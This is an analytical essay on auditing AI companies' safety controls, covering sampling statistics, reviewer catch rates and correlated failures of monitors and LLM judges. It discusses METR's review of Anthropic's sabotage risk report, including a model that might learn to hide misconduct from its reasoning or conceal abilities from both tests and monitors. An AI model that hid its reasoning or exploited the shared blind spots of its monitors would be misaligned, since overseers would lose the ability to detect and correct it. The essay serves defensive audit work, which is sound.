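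Other industries have had decades to find out what happens when safety audits concentrate on paper. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done and did not do. They found nine kinds of failure, in four groups:

- auditors misjudged how serious a threat was;
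- auditors did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse;
- people were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit;
- auditors paid too little attention to the critical hazards, either because they concentrated on paperwork or because they missed the threats while praising the company's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe the last of these as "failing silently". It is the most worrying one for an auditor with 20 good results out of 20, because a silent failure looks the same as a success until an accident happens.

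Every report in the study followed an accident, so the study can't show how often audits fail or how many accidents they prevent. Investigators also know that an accident happened, which makes a missed warning look clearer than it was at the time. The study is still useful as a list of ways audits go wrong.

A second study, *Audit masquerade* (2024), avoids the problem by looking at audits themselves. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined 327 corrective actions, the changes companies are supposed to make after an audit. The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson about the research, summarises the result as a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Hutchinson answered the episode's question, whether audits improve safety, with "Possibly, but it depends," and said that some audits were very poorly suited to exploring people's day-to-day work.

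A corrective action that changes only a document can still be worthwhile, since a clearer emergency procedure may save lives. Much of an AI company's safety work isn't physical, so the nearest equivalent to a physical improvement would be a change in what staff or software do. After each audit, the auditor can count how many corrective actions changed a test, a permission or a decision, and how many changed only the wording of a policy.

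### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

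Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years later. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks, and that the crew would not have died. The people who prepared the actual safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and their work became form-filling. Consultancy fees for the second version of the safety case exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

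In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". His list of faults in military safety cases includes obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and "audits of process only". His review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, also criticised the habit of hiring consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about.

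The Nimrod is a single, extreme case, but it had nearly everything that might reassure a reader of an audit opinion: a long document, an experienced manufacturer and an independent adviser. None of these made up for the failure to look properly for what could catch fire.

### A year without incidents

The 30 years of flying also illustrate the common mistake of arguing that a company's safety process must work because nothing has gone wrong. According to CAQ, financial auditors may not make the equivalent inference that a control is effective because other tests found no errors in the accounts. They must test the control directly.

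A company can go a year without a known incident even if its safeguards are weak. Suppose a filter blocks a serious attempt at misuse 70% of the time, and people make three such attempts in a year. The chance that it blocks all three is 0.7^3, or about 34%. If nobody makes a serious attempt, there will be no incident however poor the filter is. The company may also have had an incident and not noticed.

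The auditor should therefore ask how often something challenged the control, and how the company would have known if the control had failed. Twelve months without an incident after 500 realistic simulated attacks would be some evidence that the control works.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

The evaluator METR has published an unusually detailed account of its review of a safety argument from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would, acting on their own, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed drafts of the report from August to October 2025 and agreed that the risk was low.

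METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in an appendix how the review worked. METR read an unredacted version of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm in writing. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misconduct in its reasoning, because such penalties could teach the model to hide its misconduct.

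Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A first answer like this can be wrong even if nobody lied. An auditor who accepted it without asking for details would have relied on an assurance that Anthropic's own investigation later put in doubt.

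METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account did not differ substantially from the company's, but one interview is weak evidence. If one employee in five knew of a serious contradiction, a randomly chosen interviewee would still have an 80% chance of not knowing about it, and volunteers aren't a random sample.

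METR had to take some figures on trust. The case for low risk rested partly on the claim that the new model was not dramatically more capable than earlier ones, and that claim relied partly on Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had effectively gone into each model. METR says it could not directly verify those estimates.

These limits don't mean that METR reached the wrong conclusion. It could draw on its own earlier tests of Anthropic's models, and it judged that the models were not yet capable enough to pose a significant sabotage risk. It also described what it had not checked, which lets readers decide how much weight to give its agreement. An AI safety auditor could usefully publish a similar appendix, listing how many people the team interviewed, who chose them, and which figures the team accepted without testing.

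METR has continued these reviews in later reports, including METR (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic again shared an unredacted version.

### The case for reading documents

Documents are still worth reading, partly because reading them takes little time. An auditor who can read one process's documents in half a day would need 50 working days, or ten weeks, to read those of all 100 processes in the remainder. In-depth reviews of the same 100 would take nearly two years.

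Reading documents can also be enough to show that an argument is weak. A May review by METR (2026) found that the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

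Comparing documents with one another is even more productive. An incident plan may name a duty officer who, according to the staff list, left in January. A release form may cite a test report that staff wrote after the release. In either case at least one document is wrong, and under *AS 1105* the auditor has to resolve the contradiction and consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

Requiring companies to write things down may by itself improve safety. Sujan et al. (2016) note that several industries accept safety cases as a way to show a disciplined approach to risk, although studies suggest there is little evidence that they work as a tool for regulators. Wilkinson defends safety cases against a critical paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who suggested that companies prefer them for commercial reasons. In his experience, complying was neither cheap nor easy, and it made companies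 take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. Even Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases".

Documents are much better at showing that a process is inadequate than at showing that it is adequate. An auditor can often fail a design from the documents alone if the written rule has a gap, but a sound rule doesn't show whether anyone follows it. A quick reading of all 100 sets can therefore help pick out doubtful processes for in-depth review, like the AI tool in the previous section.

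### What a clean sample proves when reviewers miss things

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, nonsampling risk includes choosing a procedure that can't find the fault and failing to recognise a fault in a document the auditor has read. In the wording that applies until 15 December 2026, auditors can reduce this risk to a negligible level through good planning, supervision and management of the firm. The standard's formula for combining risks assumes they have.

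That may be reasonable for invoices, where a second accountant can usually settle whether the first was right. Reviews of AI safety processes have no comparable record. An auditor who can't show that the risk is negligible should quantify it.

The catch rate is the chance that reviewers recognise an inadequate process when they review it. If it is 70% and the random sample of 20 contains one inadequate process, the reviewers will miss it 30% of the time. If the sample contains two, they will miss both 9% of the time (0.3^2). The sample will therefore look clean if it contains no inadequate processes or if the reviewers miss all the ones it does contain.

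To find the new upper limit, the auditor takes a possible number of inadequate processes among the 100 and works out the chance that the sample contains 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each chance is then multiplied by the chance of missing that many, and the results are added:

chance of a clean result = P(0) + P(1) × 0.3 + P(2) × 0.3^2 + …

- If 18 of the 100 are inadequate, the chance is 5.6%.
- If 19 are inadequate, it is 4.7%.

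At 95% confidence the auditor can rule out 19 but not 18, so the upper limit is 18 instead of 12. The table gives the result for other catch rates, along with the most inadequate processes that could have slipped through a clean review of the whole top group:

| Catch rate | Upper limit in the remainder, after 20 clean random reviews | Upper limit in the top group, after 20 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
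| 100% | 12 of 100 | 0 of 20 |
| 90% | 14 of 100 | 1 of 20 |
| 80% | 16 of 100 | 1 of 20 |
| 70% | 18 of 100 | 2 of 20 |
| 50% | 26 of 100 | 4 of 20 |

The top group has no sampling risk, but with a catch rate of 70%, the reviewers can conclude only that at least 18 of its 20 processes are adequate. A clean review of all 120 processes would still leave an upper limit of 2 inadequate ones. To rule out a single missed process at 95% confidence, the reviewers would need a catch rate above 95%.

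Twenty reviews with a 70% catch rate are equivalent to about 14 perfect ones (20 × 0.7), which would give an upper limit of 17. This helps the auditor decide how much time to spend on each review. Doubling the number of random reviews by halving the time spent on each improves the limit only if the catch rate falls by less than half. If half a week is enough to read the documents but not to repeat a test, the catch rate for faults like the one in the May release could fall to almost zero.

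The calculation assumes that the reviewers are equally likely to catch each fault, and that missing one doesn't make them more likely to miss the next. A team with no security specialist breaks these assumptions, because it may miss nearly every security fault even if its average catch rate is high.

### Planting faults

The most direct way to estimate the catch rate is to hide some faults and count how many the reviewers find. Someone outside the review team, perhaps a second auditor, prepares the faults. They might attach a test report from an earlier model version to a release form, or write a test script with a different threshold from the one in the policy. The faults should go into copies of the records or of the test system, so that the exercise doesn't weaken a live safeguard.

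Suppose the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults. The best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but 20 faults is a small sample. A team with a true catch rate of only 50% would still find 14 or more about 6% of the time. A cautious auditor might therefore use the bottom row of the table and report an upper limit of 26.

Planting realistic faults is harder. AI researchers have tried something similar by deliberately training models with a hidden flaw to see whether auditors can find it. In its 2025 review, METR was not surprised that auditors succeeded, because the planted behaviours were "broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising". It thought the results gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch subtler or rarer problems. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring tools on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples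 didn't closely match what the tools were meant to detect.

Planted faults will make reviewers look better than they are if the faults are obvious, or if the reviewers know about the test and search harder than usual. One way to make the faults more realistic is to copy real ones that earlier reviewers missed. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for companies to go back over defects that were found later and record how much human and automated review each had received. Such a record would supply realistic examples, but few of the most subtle faults, because it includes only those that somebody eventually found.

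### Comparing two reviewers

In the other method, two reviewers examine the same processes without talking to each other, and the auditor compares their lists of faults. This method doesn't require planting any faults. Suppose Ana finds 10 faults, Ben finds 8, and 6 are on both lists.

- Ben found 6 of Ana's 10, so his catch rate is about 60%.
- Ana found 6 of Ben's 8, so hers is about 75%.
- The estimated total is 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13 faults. Between them they found 12, so they probably missed one or two.

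Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The method works only if a fault that Ana finds is no easier for Ben to find than any other fault. In practice, some faults are obvious to everyone. Suppose there are 20 faults, of which 10 are found by every reviewer and 10 are subtle enough that each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding any one. Each reviewer will find 12 on average, a true catch rate of 60%. But about 10.4 of the 12 will be on both lists, so comparing the lists gives an estimated catch rate of 87% and an estimated total of about 14 faults, six fewer than there are.

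Reviewers who read the same documents and interview the same manager also tend to miss the same things. The auditor can reduce this by giving them different starting points. Ana might begin with the written policy and the safety lead, and Ben with the server logs and the engineers. If their lists still overlap heavily, the high catch rate is more believable.

If both reviewers in the running example find every process adequate, the auditor has no inadequate processes to compare and can't calculate anything. The auditor then has to compare smaller faults, such as individual deviations or unclear instructions, and assume that reviewers who catch those also catch the serious ones. That assumption is doubtful, because a late signature is much easier to see than a test that leaves out the web browser. Planted faults are therefore the better method when reviewers find no inadequate processes.

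A second review also takes as much time as the first. Suppose Ana and Ben together catch 90% of inadequate processes, while either alone catches 70%. In the time needed for 20 single reviews, they can double-review only 10 processes. Those 10 double reviews are worth 9 perfect ones, while the 20 single reviews are worth 14. It makes more sense to review all 20 once and have a second person repeat a random 5 of them.

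## Allowing for controls that fail together

Safety processes can share weaknesses, as reviewers can, because one company runs them all. Controls are correlated when a shared cause makes them tend to fail together.

An AI company gives its safety processes many such causes:

- Staff. A safety lead who approves releases for six products will apply the same misunderstanding to all six.
- Tools. If the alert system drops messages at weekends, incident response and the review of misuse reports both lose them.
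- Test infrastructure. The open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, described earlier, affected tests of more than one Claude model.
- Monitoring models. A company may use one AI model to screen user conversations, watch its internal agents and grade its safety tests. All three then miss any kind of misconduct that the model can't recognise.
- AI-written code. A coding model that misreads a requirement can repeat the mistake in the software behind dozens of processes.

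Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. People may also be checking code less closely. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines in a large set of public AI projects had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments are a crude measure of attention, and companies may review their private code differently. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher who says that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first one wrote. The reviewer then has nearly all the same weaknesses as the author.

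If control failures are correlated, a clean sample of 20 reviews can give an auditor less evidence than 20 independent reviews would, but a good result in one process can also be evidence about related processes.

### How correlation shrinks a sample

Suppose the 100 processes in the remainder belong to 10 teams, with 10 processes each. Getting to know a team takes time, so the auditor picks 5 teams at random, reviews 4 processes in each, and finds all 20 adequate. If the processes within each team were either all adequate or all inadequate, the auditor would have learned only about those 5 teams.

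The within-team correlation, written ρ, measures how close the company is to that extreme. It is 0 if two processes in the same team are no more alike than two from different teams, and 1 if a team's processes always pass or fail together. With *m* reviews in each team, statisticians calculate a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 4 reviews per team and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Dividing 20 by 2.5 gives 8, so the 20 reviews provide about as much information as 8 independent ones. If 30 of the 100 processes were inadequate, the chance that 8 random reviews would all be clean is 5.1%. If 31 were inadequate, it is 4.5%. The upper limit is therefore about 30 inadequate processes.

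| Within-team correlation | Design effect | 20 reviews are worth | Upper limit among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | About 15 | About 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 8 | About 30 |

These limits are approximate. The design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, so using it to set a limit after a clean sample goes somewhat beyond its intended use. It also assumes that every pair of processes in a team is equally correlated, and does not account for the auditor having visited half of all the teams.

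With only ten teams, the auditor can check the worst case directly. If three whole teams were inadequate, the chance that a sample of five teams would miss all three is 8.3%. With four, it is 2.4%. Trying other arrangements of the faults gives a worst-case limit of 31, which the auditor can report even if they can't justify any particular correlation.

This penalty arises because the auditor left five teams out. A simple random sample of 20 from the whole list keeps its limit of 12 no matter how the faults cluster, and a sample stratified by team has a limit of 13.

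Random selection doesn't protect the earlier calculation about luck in the top group. If the results were independent, 20 adequate processes were compatible with each having had up to a 13.9% chance of being inadequate. If the 20 came from five teams with a correlation of 0.5, that upper limit would be about 31%. An auditor who trusted the ranking and applied the higher rate to the remainder would expect as many as 31 inadequate processes there rather than 14.

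### What a pass says about the rest of the team

The same correlation also helps the auditor. When a team's processes tend to be good or bad together, four passes suggest that the team works carefully, so its other processes are more likely to be adequate.

The beta-binomial model puts a number on this. Each team has its own rate of inadequate processes, which the auditor doesn't know, and these rates vary from team to team. A high correlation means that they vary a lot, with some teams nearly faultless and others poor. The auditor starts with an expected rate *p*, called the prior, and lowers it after each pass. After *n* passes in a team, the expected rate for its other processes is:

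*p* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is the design effect again. If the prior is 20% and the correlation is 0.5, one pass lowers the expected rate to 10%, two lower it to 6.7%, and four lower it to 4% (0.2 × 0.5 / 2.5).

| Within-team correlation | Expected rate after four passes | Chance that the team's other six processes are all adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 47% |
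| 0.5 | 4% | 84% |

At a correlation of zero, the four passes don't change the estimate for the other six processes, because processes on the same team are then no more alike than processes on different teams. Even at 0.5, there is a 16% chance that at least one of the six is inadequate, so the auditor still couldn't say that none is.

In this simple version of the model, passes in one team don't affect the expected rate in another. Of the 80 processes the auditor hasn't reviewed, 30 belong to the five teams visited and 50 to the other five. The expected number of inadequate ones is therefore 30 × 4% + 50 × 20%, or about 11. If the auditor had reviewed two processes in each of the ten teams, the expected number would have been 80 × 6.7%, or about 5. Both plans take 20 reviews, but the auditor learns more by visiting every team.

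An auditor who assumes a correlation of 0.5 to extend good results within a team can't then count 20 reviews from five teams as 20 independent ones. To avoid favoring the company, the auditor should use a high correlation when judging how much evidence the sample provides and a low one when extending a pass to other processes.

The prior matters just as much, because every expected rate in the table is proportional to it. An auditor who started with a prior of 40% would end with an expected rate of 8% instead of 4%.

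### Estimating the correlation

The auditor has to justify the correlation with evidence, because the results depend heavily on it. A clean sample doesn't provide that evidence, because if all 20 processes are adequate, the auditor can't see whether inadequate ones cluster.

Earlier audits are a better source. Suppose the internal audit team has reviewed 50 pairs of processes, each pair drawn at random from one team. In 6 pairs both processes were inadequate, in 8 only one was, and in 36 neither was. That makes 20 inadequate processes out of 100, or 20%. If the results within each pair were independent, both processes would have been inadequate in about 2 of the 50 pairs (4%) instead of 6.

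Of the 20 inadequate processes, 12 had an inadequate partner. So when one process in a team is inadequate, the chance that another is also inadequate is 60%, compared with 20% overall. The correlation is the share of the possible increase that occurred:

ρ = (60% − 20%) / (100% − 20%) = 0.5

With only fifty pairs, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8. With four passes and a prior of 20%, the expected rate for the rest of the team would be 10% at a correlation of 0.2 and about 1% at 0.8. The auditor should report that range instead of the 4% in the middle.

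A company that has never had an audit has no such pairs. Most processes have a few deviations, so the auditor could check whether these cluster by team. But missed signatures may cluster because one manager is careless about forms, and that doesn't show whether design faults cluster too. A correlation borrowed from another company is even weaker evidence, unless the two companies organise their teams and tools in similar ways. When deciding whether to extend a pass, an auditor without good evidence should assume a correlation of zero, and so not extend it.

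Teams are only one way to group processes. If two teams use the same test environment, their processes may be more alike than two processes within either team. An auditor who groups only by team would wrongly treat the teams as independent.

### Multiplying the failure rates of layered controls

Companies often put several controls between a model and a disaster. A dangerous-capability test, a filter and a monitor might each miss a problem 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three miss it, which is correct only if the controls fail independently.

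Financial auditors multiply risks in a similar way. An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard gives an example where a serious error is certain to be present, the company's controls miss it half the time, and the auditor's other tests miss it 30% of the time. If the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, they can accept a 33% risk that the sample misses the error, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.05. The standard defines each later risk as the chance of missing an error that the earlier steps have already missed. Multiplying risks defined this way is always correct, so they don't have to be independent, although the standard describes them that way.

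Multiplying controls' ordinary failure rates underestimates how often they all fail if they tend to miss the same behaviour. Suppose a capability test and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour, but a model that can hide an ability from the test can usually hide it from the monitor too. If the monitor misses 60% of what the test missed, the two together miss 6%, not the 1% you would get by multiplying their ordinary rates.

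Nuclear engineers have studied such common-cause failures for decades, because a reactor's backup pumps and generators are useless if they all stop at once. The simplest model has one parameter, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If each component fails with probability *Q*, then:

- it fails on its own with probability (1 − β) × *Q*;
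- the whole group fails together with probability β × *Q*.

Suppose each control fails 1% of the time and β is 10%. Two controls both fail independently with probability 0.009^2, or 0.000081, and fail together from a shared cause with probability 0.001. The total is about 0.00108.

| Number of controls | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
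| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding controls after the second hardly helps, because the shared cause defeats all of them. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would lower the chance that three controls all fail to about 1 in 9,900. A company with three layers should therefore usually use its next month of work to separate them rather than build a fourth.

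The beta factor model exaggerates by assuming that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more detailed model that also counts causes affecting only some of the components. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, works through an example with three emergency diesel generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing while running. Only about 0.35% of failures in such a group stop all three generators. Yet shared causes account for about 85% of the chance of losing all three, because three separate failures at once are so unlikely.

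One failure also changes the estimate for the other generators. Before any failure, the chance of losing all three in a way that involves a shared cause is about 1 in 9,500. After one generator fails, that chance rises to about 1 in 255. The analysts are not allowed to cancel this increase just because the other two generators then pass a test. Generators with a shared weakness would probably pass too, since the weakness would rarely cause a failure on any given day.

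The handbook also describes a preliminary review of 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021. Only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units at the same site. Separation into units therefore seems to help a good deal, although the plants recorded failures unit by unit, which makes failures across units harder to spot. Teams at an AI company may be less separate than reactor units, which have their own pumps. Two teams may run the same software, and a bad update would reach both within minutes.

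Nobody has compiled a comparable failure record for AI safety controls, so any β an auditor chooses is a judgement. Showing the result for several values, as in the table for correlations, is better than leaving β out, which is the same as setting it to zero.

### Programs written independently

In the 1980s, many software engineers hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Separating the teams was meant to make their failures independent. If three versions rarely failed on the same input, the two correct versions would usually outvote a faulty one.

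In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

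Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The students hadn't copied from each other, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were hard. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and which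 they had corrected.

Knight and Leveson had tested one small program written by students, and they concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it never works. Supporters of voting attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing their work.

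*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million-test stage. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

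Changing the programming language made little difference to the number of joint failures. Shape of Code reports between 424 and 426 among the programs in each language. If the programs failed independently, the expected number would be only 6 in Pascal, 6 in Rust and 57 in Python.

Majority voting still removed about two thirds of the failures, which is well worth having. On average, a single program failed 387 times in the million tests, and a group of three voting by majority failed 131 times. Over two thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed less than once in the million tests.

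Two teams can produce the same fault without sharing a manager or a tool, or even talking to each other. If a company's capability tests and its monitoring both depend on recognising when a model is hiding something, both teams may fail because nobody knows how to do that well.

### AI systems that check one another

AI companies increasingly use models to check other models and may count a second model's agreement as a second opinion. That agreement is weaker evidence if the models make the same mistakes.

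In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models studied are now old, but the finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect that better models will make more independent mistakes.

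Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same error. The overrating was often worse for models from the judge's own company. A company that has its best model grade the safety tests of its smaller models should expect the same problem.

The design effect can show what a whole panel of judges is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

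9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much as 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

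Forecasting errors can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent models.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. Using several models therefore helps, but much less than their number suggests.

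None of these studies tested a company's actual safety monitors, and the correlation varies from task to task. An auditor should therefore measure it on the monitors in question, using cases where the right answer is known. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the number of joint failures expected under independence by multiplying the two failure counts and dividing by the number of tests. Suppose the auditor replays 200 recorded examples of misconduct, and one monitor misses 20 while another misses 30. If the misses were independent, the auditor would expect 20 × 30 / 200, or 3, joint misses. If both monitors miss the same 15, they fail together five times as often as the company would estimate by multiplying their miss rates.

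Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, ran this kind of test on three small models judging factual claims. They made true claims false by changing a number or swapping a name. All three models accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent: 3 times as often when a number was wrong, and 18 times as often when a name was wrong. A common safeguard is to ask for a human or a stronger check whenever the models disagree, but it can't catch these cases because the models agree.

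The same three models no longer made any unanimous errors in the test when they had a trustworthy reference text to check each claim against. Similarly, a safety monitor could check an agent's own account against the server logs of what the agent did. A real monitor won't always have a reference that good. When Zhou and Lin used references found by an ordinary search, the models still accepted fewer false claims, but they also rejected more true ones.

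### Mapping the shared causes

An auditor can't settle the question by testing the controls together until a joint failure appears. It would take about 3 million attempts without a joint failure to show at 95% confidence that two controls fail together less than once in a million attempts. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no practical experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

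Finding the shared causes and testing each one is more practical. The auditor can draw up a table with the 120 processes as rows and everything they depend on as columns: people, tools, test environments, monitoring models, coding models, written templates and data sources. NRC's analysts look for similar links, such as shared design, maintenance and environment, though according to the NRC handbook there is no current guidance on how to weigh them.

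The table has to list the components inside each product as well as the product's name. In 1998, packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The two kinds of pump were meant to back each other up, but they had similar parts inside. Likewise, monitoring tools that a company buys from two different suppliers may run on the same underlying model. The auditor should ask each supplier which model its tool uses, since the company may never have asked.

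Staff will forget some dependencies, so the auditor should also look for them by experiment. In a test copy of the company's systems, an engineer can switch off the central log store for an hour while the auditor records which monitors stop working. If seven stop and the company's table listed only three of them, the table was missing four.

Once the table is ready, the auditor tests the causes that affect the most processes or the most dangerous ones:

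| Shared cause | Direct test |
|---|---|
| Test environments | From inside each type of environment, try to reach the internet |
| Monitoring model | Replay known misconduct, including kinds that its designers did not have in mind |
| Coding and reviewing models | Plant faults in a copy of the code, and count how many pass both the models and the human reviewers |
| Alert system | Send a realistic test alert on a Sunday, and time the response |
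| One approver for many releases | Include a flawed request among the genuine ones in a test copy of the approval system |

Suppose 12 processes in the top group and 40 in the remainder depend on the same alert system, and testing it takes a week. The auditor would learn something about all 52 processes from that test, but would learn mainly about one process from an additional in-depth review. If the alert system fails, the fault may affect all 52, including the 12 in the top group that had already passed.

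If the alert system passes, the auditor has removed one reason why the 40 processes might be inadequate. They can still have faults of their own, such as a rule that leaves out changes to existing models. If earlier audits had traced half of all inadequate processes to the alert system, a convincing pass would roughly halve the expected rate of inadequacy among the 40. The pass would hardly change that rate if those audits had traced none to the system, however many processes use it.

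The map can also guide repairs. Nuclear plants routinely reduce common-cause failures by staggering changes to duplicate equipment, using different maintenance staff and keeping it physically apart. An AI company could update one monitor a week before the other, or have different people maintain the test environments and the monitoring. It could also choose a reviewing model from a different developer than the coding model, though the studies of correlated errors suggest this helps only partly.

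When a company replaces a shared component such as its monitoring model, the audit findings may no longer apply to any process that relies on that component. The auditor should ask the company to report each replacement and should repeat the direct test afterward.

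## Rules other inspectors follow for sites they do not visit

An auditor who tests a shared alert system learns something about every process that depends on it. Certifiers, drug inspectors and financial auditors go further and vouch for sites, products or offices they have not examined, provided that one system governs them all. Each group has written rules for this.

### Ten visits for a hundred sites

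A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run part of its work, such as quality or information security. A certifier audits the system against a standard and issues a certificate. If a bank has a hundred branches, the certifier rarely visits them all.

The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the bodies that oversee certifiers, wrote the rules for such cases in a document called MD 1. IAF closed on 1 January 2026, and its website refers visitors to a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. In the June 2023 text of MD 1, IAF (2023) allows a certifier to visit only some of the sites if:

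- all sites belong to one management system, under a central function that has authority over them and that the organisation has not outsourced;
- the sites do very similar work;
- the organisation's own internal audits cover every site;
- the central function collects and analyses data from every site and can order changes at any of them.

The minimum number of visits is the square root of the number of sites, rounded up, with reductions for later audits. For 100 sites:

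| Audit | Formula | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| First audit | √100 | 10 |
| Check in each of the next two years | 0.6 × √100 | 6 |
| Renewal in the third year | √100, or 0.8 × √100 if the system has proved effective | 10 or 8 |

The certifier must choose at least a quarter of the sites at random, which means 3 of the first 10. It picks the others to differ as much as possible, considering complaints, earlier results, size and recent changes. It must visit more sites if the work is especially risky or complex, and audit the central function every year.

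Some certifiers have tried to visit fewer sites. One planned to interview representatives of two sites at head office instead of visiting those sites. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, rejected this in *Question 48.7 On-site evaluation for multi-site certifications* (2024), on the grounds that a person is not a site and that the certifier would not have observed the work or checked the records. An AI safety auditor who meets all the team leads in one conference room has the same problem. Another certifier, described in European Accreditation's *Question 42.6 IAF MD 1, Sampling and audit time calculation*, merged small sites into one before taking the square root of the number of sites to set the number of visits. A company with 26 sites needs 6 visits, but if the certifier could merge them into 9, it would need only 3.

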